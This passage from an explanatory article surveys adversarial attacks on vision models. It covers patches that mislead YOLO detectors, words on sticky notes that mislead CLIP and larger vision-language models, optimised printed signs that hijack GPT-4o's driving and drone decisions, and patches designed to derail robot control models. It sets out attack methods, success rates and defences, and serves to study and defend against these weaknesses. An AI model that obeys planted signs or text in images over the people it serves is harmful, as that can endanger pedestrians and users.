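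One patch per category did about as much damage when tested on new pictures. The effect varied widely between categories. Average precision fell from 79% to 30% for aeroplanes but stayed at 77% for dining tables.

In a further test, Saha and colleagues tried to change how the detector labeled the other objects. For each category, they took 500 pictures that contained no object of that category and scored the detector as if every object in them belonged to it. The patches raised mAP on these false labels from 0 to 18.6%. The score is modest, but it means the detector sometimes drew a box around one object and labeled it as another because of a pattern in the corner. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model calling the banana itself a toaster.

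### How the corner affects the rest of the picture

YOLO processes the whole picture at once, and its later layers combine information from such large areas that the scores for one box can depend on pixels anywhere in the picture. This usually makes the detector more accurate. For example, a car is more likely where there is a road, and a detector can learn this from its training pictures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score s for "there is an object here" is a sum of 3 points from the object and 1 point from its surroundings. A detector can turn such a score into a probability with

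p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

so a score of 4 gives 98%. If a patch elsewhere changes the contribution of the surroundings from 1 to −5, the total is −2 and the probability falls to 12%, although the 3 points from the object haven't changed.

To test this explanation, Saha and colleagues shrank the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single pixel, so those layers could not mix neighbouring locations. The detector became much worse on ordinary pictures, with an mAP of 59.6%, but the patch had no effect on it. They also trained a normal detector with a penalty for letting anything outside a box influence that box's label. Its mAP stayed at 76.1% without a patch and fell to 64.8% with one, compared with 56.2% for the detector trained without the penalty.

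The effect must therefore travel through the connections that carry context. The search probably found a pattern that sends a far stronger signal along these connections than any ordinary surroundings do. The out-of-place object in the corner was also unusual context, but it had no effect. The patch's effect therefore doesn't show that the detector uses it as context in the way people use a desk to recognise a blurred keyboard.

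The objection partly explains the banana case, because it gives a good reason for a classifier to name something other than the banana. It may also explain some of the low-confidence results on stop-sign photographs. It can't explain the high-confidence impersonations or the missing aeroplanes, because in those cases the right answer was available and the patch didn't make any other answer correct.

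### The same test for people and models

None of these experiments gave people and a model the same task. Saha and colleagues write that people rarely misjudge an object because of something that doesn't overlap it, but they didn't test this. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Buckner warns against comparing machines with an exaggerated view of human ability. Assuming that a patch would never mislead anyone risks making that mistake.

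Experimenters have to ask people and the model the same question, which is difficult when the picture shows a whole table of objects. They could draw a box around one object, ask people what is inside it, and compare their answers with a detector's label for that box. With a classifier, they could crop the picture to a single object with the patch on it.

People and the model should also choose from the same labels. For the banana, these might be "banana", "toaster", "radio" and a few others, plus "none of these". Some of the wrong labels should name objects that share visible features with the patch, because Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and a network nearly vanished when the options included such labels.

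It is easy to give people a "none of these" button but harder to give a model one. The obvious method, counting any answer below a certain confidence as "none", can fail badly. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual adversarial example by changing pictures so heavily that many became coloured noise, while the network kept its original, correct label with nearly 100% confidence. Detectors that relied on confidence to flag strange pictures caught none of them. A detector that measured how far a picture's internal features lay from those of ordinary pictures caught all of them, until Borji designed the changes to evade it too. A fair test would therefore need a model with a proper "none" answer, perhaps learned from pictures of unrelated objects. The test's designers should also check that people and the model choose "none" about equally often on ordinary pictures.

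Viewing time has no exact equivalent in a network, so it is probably best to show the pictures to some people for a fraction of a second and to others for as long as they like. If the patch misleads only the first group, extra time helps protect people.

Firestone's idea of fitting the task to each species also applies to how test images are chosen. In one experiment he discusses, people could recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrank past a critical size, when they suddenly failed. Networks declined gradually on the same crops, which looked like a basic difference, but the experimenters had chosen the crops using people. When other researchers chose crops using networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

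An algorithm also chooses a patch for its effect on one particular model. Nobody can run the same search on a person, so a patch that doesn't mislead people doesn't prove that no visible pattern could. It would be fairer to compare people with a model that also wasn't used to make the patch. The difference could then be small, since the ten published patches almost never produced their target label on the two transformers that weren't used to make them.

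The last ingredient is a control patch of the same size, aimed at a different class. Let t be the share of answers that name the target and c the share that are correct, with the subscript 1 for the real patch and 0 for the control. Then

R = (t₁ / c₁) / (t₀ / c₀)

measures how much the patch's particular pattern multiplies the odds of the wrong answer. Suppose people answer "toaster" 2% of the time and "banana" 96% with the toaster patch, and 1% and 97% with the control. For them R is about 2. If a model's figures are 90% and 5% with the patch and 1% and 95% with the control, its R is 1,710. Both numbers now come from answers to one question with one list of labels, so the difference between them can't be due to the rules.

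### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have run this test with adversarial patches. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) ran one with ordinary stickers, which were pieces of other images pasted over a photograph. Nineteen people saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "fruit" or "tool". The researchers sorted the answers of 58 models into the same 16 categories. They also removed photographs that contained objects from more than one category, so that each remaining photograph had only one correct answer before the stickers were added.

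The best model did far better on the stickers than the best person. People may be good at ignoring a sticker, but these stickers hid parts of the object, so people had to identify it from what was left. Many models also did poorly. One large model trained on pictures from the web was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% on clean photographs. After further training on pictures with these distortions, it reached 67.4%, so the stickers had left plenty of usable information.

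Nobody had optimised the stickers to produce a particular answer. The published comparison measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people's and models' wrong answers tended to name what was on the stickers. A test of evidential weight would need that information. Participants also had no "none of these" option.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, gave people and models the same two labels. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained classifiers labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

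When two classifiers give opposite answers and a person has to pick one of them, exactly one classifier agrees with the person, so the average agreement rate has to be 50%. The individual rates are more informative. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time when it disagreed with another, so none consistently agreed with people. By contrast, the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

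A better comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The generated pictures contained no patches, and the researchers had selected them to make models disagree. But the gap of 14 percentage points remained even though people and models had the same two options.

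## What happens with models that read text and describe scenes?

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can report a banana, a notebook and a garish sticker in the banana photograph instead of giving the whole scene one label. Such models can also read words in an image, so a visible cue can mislead them through its meaning as well as its pattern.

Researchers have tried three kinds of cue on models that read text. The first is an optimised pattern, like the toaster sticker, which means little or nothing to most people. The second is a word with a clear meaning, such as one on a note beside an apple, which people know doesn't change the fruit. The third is a written command, such as a homemade sign telling traffic to keep moving. The command may concern the task, but people can judge that its writer has no authority over them.

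### A word on an apple

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures from the internet made the two lists similar when picture and caption belonged together. Engineers can use CLIP as a classifier by writing a caption for each label and picking the label whose caption best matches the picture.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They attribute such errors to units in the network that respond to both a thing and its name. One unit responds to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI describes using this unit to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

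Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives a caption as

score = xᵀ W t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x lists how strongly each unit in a late layer responds to the picture, t is the caption's list of numbers, and W is a fixed table of weights. The formula includes the strength of each unit's response but not its cause. If dollar signs make the piggy-bank unit respond as strongly as a real piggy bank would, the unit adds just as much to the score for "piggy bank". Other units could still tip the balance, since some respond mainly to lettering.

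CLIP probably learned to read because reading helps with captions. A photograph of a shop often shows the shop's name, and the caption often includes it too. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the lettering is a useful feature, and it misleads the model only when somebody writes the wrong word.

For *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers measured the effect by printing a piece of text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. Without the text, a classifier built on CLIP labelled 74.2% of photographs correctly. A word for rubbish produced the label "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. The researchers had found both by looking at which text the relevant units responded to, and the success of this method is good evidence for their explanation. But they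 selected the published texts for their effect, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary word would mislead CLIP.

Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's errors with the Stroop effect. In the Stroop task, though, a conflicting word mostly slows people down, whereas it made CLIP give the wrong answer.

### Sticky notes and larger models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of words on a much wider range of objects and models. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Their 1,162 photographs show 660 different objects.

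For comparison, the researchers digitally covered the writing with the note's own colour. The blank note stayed in the picture, so any difference in accuracy comes from the word and not from the note itself.

Every model chose between two labels, the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the word was visible. The researchers also tested eleven larger vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model. The table shows one CLIP model and nine of the larger ones. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the ratio R from the previous section, the factor by which the word multiplied the odds of a wrong answer.

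| Model | Correct with blank note | Correct with word | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | about 250 |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | about 28 |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | about 64 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | about 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | about 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | about 106 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | about 8 |
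| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | about 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | about 14 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | about 6 |

CLIP chose the word on the note over the object in about two thirds of the pictures. GPT-4o nearly always named the object, though the word still made errors more likely. The ratio of its errors with the word to its errors with a blank note is approximate, because it got only about six pictures wrong with the blank note.

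The three LLaVA models all use the CLIP model in the first row as their image encoder. The largest still chose the right label 84.9% of the time, so the encoder must pass on enough information about the object even when CLIP itself would choose the word. Larger language models apparently make better use of that information. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the larger models also did better on tests of reading text in images, so their better results with the notes aren't simply due to an inability to read them.

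Size is only part of the explanation. Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. Models with the same design scored from 68.4% to 91.8% with the word visible, depending on the photographs and captions used to train them. Some of the high scorers may just be bad at reading text, which would help them on this test.

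GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest scores. Their size may be the reason, but this is a guess because their developers don't publish it. These versions date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, earlier work found that CLIP's sensitivity to written words comes from certain attention heads in the later layers of its image encoder. Attention heads work in parallel within a transformer layer, and these heads pass information from the written part of the picture into the summary that CLIP compares with the captions. The paper also reports that the weakness appears in models of different sizes.

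*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) changed the parts of the encoder that carry mostly word information, without retraining the model. This made object classification substantially more robust to misleading words and helped several larger vision-language models answer questions about pictures with misleading text. These parts must contribute to the errors and not just respond to lettering, since changing them changed the answers.

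According to *Dyslexify* (2025), earlier defences included further training and adding a learned prefix to the captions. Any defence that makes a model worse at reading text is a problem if the model also needs to read road signs.

### Signs that give orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether written commands could change the decisions of models that control vehicles. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". They used two general-purpose vision-language models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, in three tasks:

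- In the driving task, the model used six camera images to choose the car's next action. The researchers wanted it to do something unsafe, such as driving on while people were crossing.
- In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs. The researchers put a sign on the crowded one.
- In the tracking task, a drone was looking for a particular department's police car, and the researchers put lettering on a civilian car.

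Showing the model a written command often failed, so the researchers had a language model suggest short phrases, tried them on the target model, and searched for a combination of wording and colours that worked across many pictures. They needed only the target model's answers, not access to its inner workings.

The paper's introduction gives top success rates of 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports the same numbers. The revised paper's results section gives 81.8%, 72.8% and 92.0% for GPT-4o. All these rates are for the pictures used in the search. The next table shows how often the models gave the researchers' chosen answer on new pictures.

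| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The signs affected GPT-4o more than InternVL2.5, although InternVL2.5 made more mistakes without them. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. GPT-4o was also the best model at handling irrelevant words on sticky notes, yet it was very easy to mislead with a sign. The two tests differ in other ways, since nobody optimised the sticky notes and the signs addressed a decision, not the name of an object. But the results show that a model can be good at ignoring one sort of text and poor at ignoring another.

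GPT-4o seems to have responded to the meaning of the signs, not just to familiar letter shapes. In individual driving examples, it followed commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. The CLIP models from 2021 could read some words in several European languages, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which the models responded to the meaning of words in a non-Latin script.

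The meaning of the words can't be all that matters, though, because in one driving example a sign failed in one pair of colours and succeeded in another with the same wording. The colours may have made the sign easier to read or more like an official one, but we can't tell which from the example. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that fonts also affected the outcome and that why the method works "isn't fully understood". Burbano and colleagues include font in their mathematical description of the problem, but they searched only over wording and colour in their main experiments, so the evidence for colour is stronger than the evidence for font.

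Signs could also fit one picture too closely. When the researchers searched for a separate landing sign for each picture, the signs succeeded 84.4% of the time on the pictures they were made for but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. The signs they had optimised for many pictures at once did better on new pictures.

### Would people ignore these signs too?

The tracking task had the highest success rate, but it is the weakest evidence that models use cues people disregard, because people also recognise police cars by their lettering. Someone who saw the name of a police department on a civilian car might well believe it was a police car.

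The landing task is a better test than the driving task because the sign's text contradicted what was visible on the roof. In the driving task, people could see both the pedestrians and the sign, and would presumably know that a stranger's placard doesn't give them permission to drive through a crossing. In one example with a real stop sign in view, GPT-4o recommended stopping, but it recommended a turn after the researchers added their own sign.

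People sometimes obey unofficial-looking signs, for example when a worker directs traffic around an accident. Burbano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car also needs to understand such workers, so making it ignore all text would create new problems. They argue that the model has to judge whether an instruction fits the situation. People do something similar when they consider who put up a sign and why.

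The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car in a hallway. GPT-4o gave the command they wanted 87.8% of the time with the sign on another robot vehicle and 92.5% with the sign standing nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. The runs without a sign also left out the object that had carried it, so a blank sign on the same object, like the blank sticky notes in *SCAM*, would have been a better control.

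None of these tests involved cars on sale. The driving pictures came from a public collection of street scenes, the drone tests used simulators, and the physical tests used the small robot car. A representative of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on one such model for sensing and control. A source at a self-driving company said that vision-language models do not yet control any production car by themselves. Both have reasons to reassure the public, but their point is plausible. In the commercial traffic-sign tests, too, other parts of the car's software helped limit the stickers' effect.

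### Does it help to describe the sign?

In the hallway test, GPT-4o could evidently describe the sign and still choose the action it indicated. Its explanation correctly mentioned a vehicle with a sign on it and said that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason for thinking that moving forward was safe. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Asking a model to describe the scene first might help if it goes wrong because it never separates the sign from the rest of the scene.

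In the driving task, the model also answered questions about the scene before choosing an action. The signs still succeeded about 82% of the time with GPT-4o, so describing the scene is not a reliable defence against commands. The task had no version without these questions, so we don't know whether they helped a little.

Description may help more when the text only names the wrong object. After Goh and colleagues published their apple example, people who tried CLIP informally reported far fewer errors when they worded the labels more carefully, for example by mentioning the piece of paper. The caption "an apple with a note saying iPod" fits both the fruit and the writing, so CLIP no longer has to choose between them. This suggests that the available labels partly caused the original error. They can't be the only cause, because people given just "apple" and "iPod" would presumably still choose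 "apple".

Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Cheng, Xiao and Xu claim that more informative prompts can also reduce the effect of misleading words on larger models. They warn that they questioned the models in a simple way, and that testing several prompts might give a more reliable measure. A direct test would show the same model the same picture twice, and ask it to describe the note before naming the object on only one of those occasions. The test should include blank notes, in case describing anything makes the model more careful.

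When asked to describe a sign, a model reports the sign and its wording. It must still judge whether the sign should affect the decision, as people do with stickers.

### Patterns without a meaning

Burbano and colleagues also tried a more traditional adversarial patch on LLaVA-1.6 in the landing task, with full access to the model. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture made the model choose the wrong roof 10% of the time, compared with 0% without it. A patch covering 64% raised this to 40%. The larger patch may have worked just by hiding the scene, since a model that could see neither of the two roofs and guessed would be wrong about half the time.

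The researchers suggest that the smaller patch had little effect because the model considers the whole picture and reasons step by step. That is possible, but they ran only one search on one model, and a better search might have found a stronger patch. In one published example, the patch also partly garbled the model's description and led it to report that most of the people were on the wrong roof. Asking for a description would be little help if a patch can corrupt it like this.

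Much of the recent work on patches concerns vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses a common design with four parts, which can be written as

a = f_act( f_llm( f_prj( f_v(x) ), c ) )

Here x is the camera image and c is the instruction. The vision encoder f_v turns the image into features, f_prj converts them into a form the language model f_llm can use, f_llm combines them with the instruction, and f_act turns the result into a movement a.

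The search for a patch works like the search for the toaster sticker, but with a different goal. It might maximise the difference between the robot's movements with and without the patch, rather than the probability of "toaster".

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker could observe only the beginning of a robot's task. They used those first images to design a fixed patch, which stayed in view for the rest of the task. They chose its position using the model's attention, and designed it to disrupt both finding the right object and moving smoothly. They report that the patch significantly reduced the robots' success rates in simulation and in real-world tests.

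*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) ties the patch to the object the robot is supposed to handle. It aims for one patch that disrupts several tasks and works on several models, including some that weren't used to design it. The method searches for a patch that pushes the model away from its normal internal state just before it produces a movement. The search also simulates how the patch would look from different cameras and when partly covered.

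A robot can fail at a task for many reasons, so failure alone is weak evidence about how much weight the model gives to a pattern. In the OpenVLA tests described earlier, even a random patch made the robot fail more often. Small disturbances can also add up over a long task. Suppose a robot has to complete 50 steps and a patch ruins each with a probability of just 1%, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is

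0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the robot would fail 39% of the time, although the patch had no serious effect on 99 steps out of 100.

Making a robot perform a chosen movement is more like impersonating a chosen person with printed glasses, because an arbitrary odd object is unlikely to cause it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches meant to drive the robot towards a chosen action whenever they are in view. One version of the method uses full access to the model, while another uses only the actions the model predicts. If a robot made the chosen movement with such a patch in view, but not with an equally natural-looking patch aimed at a different movement, its model would have to be responding to that particular pattern.
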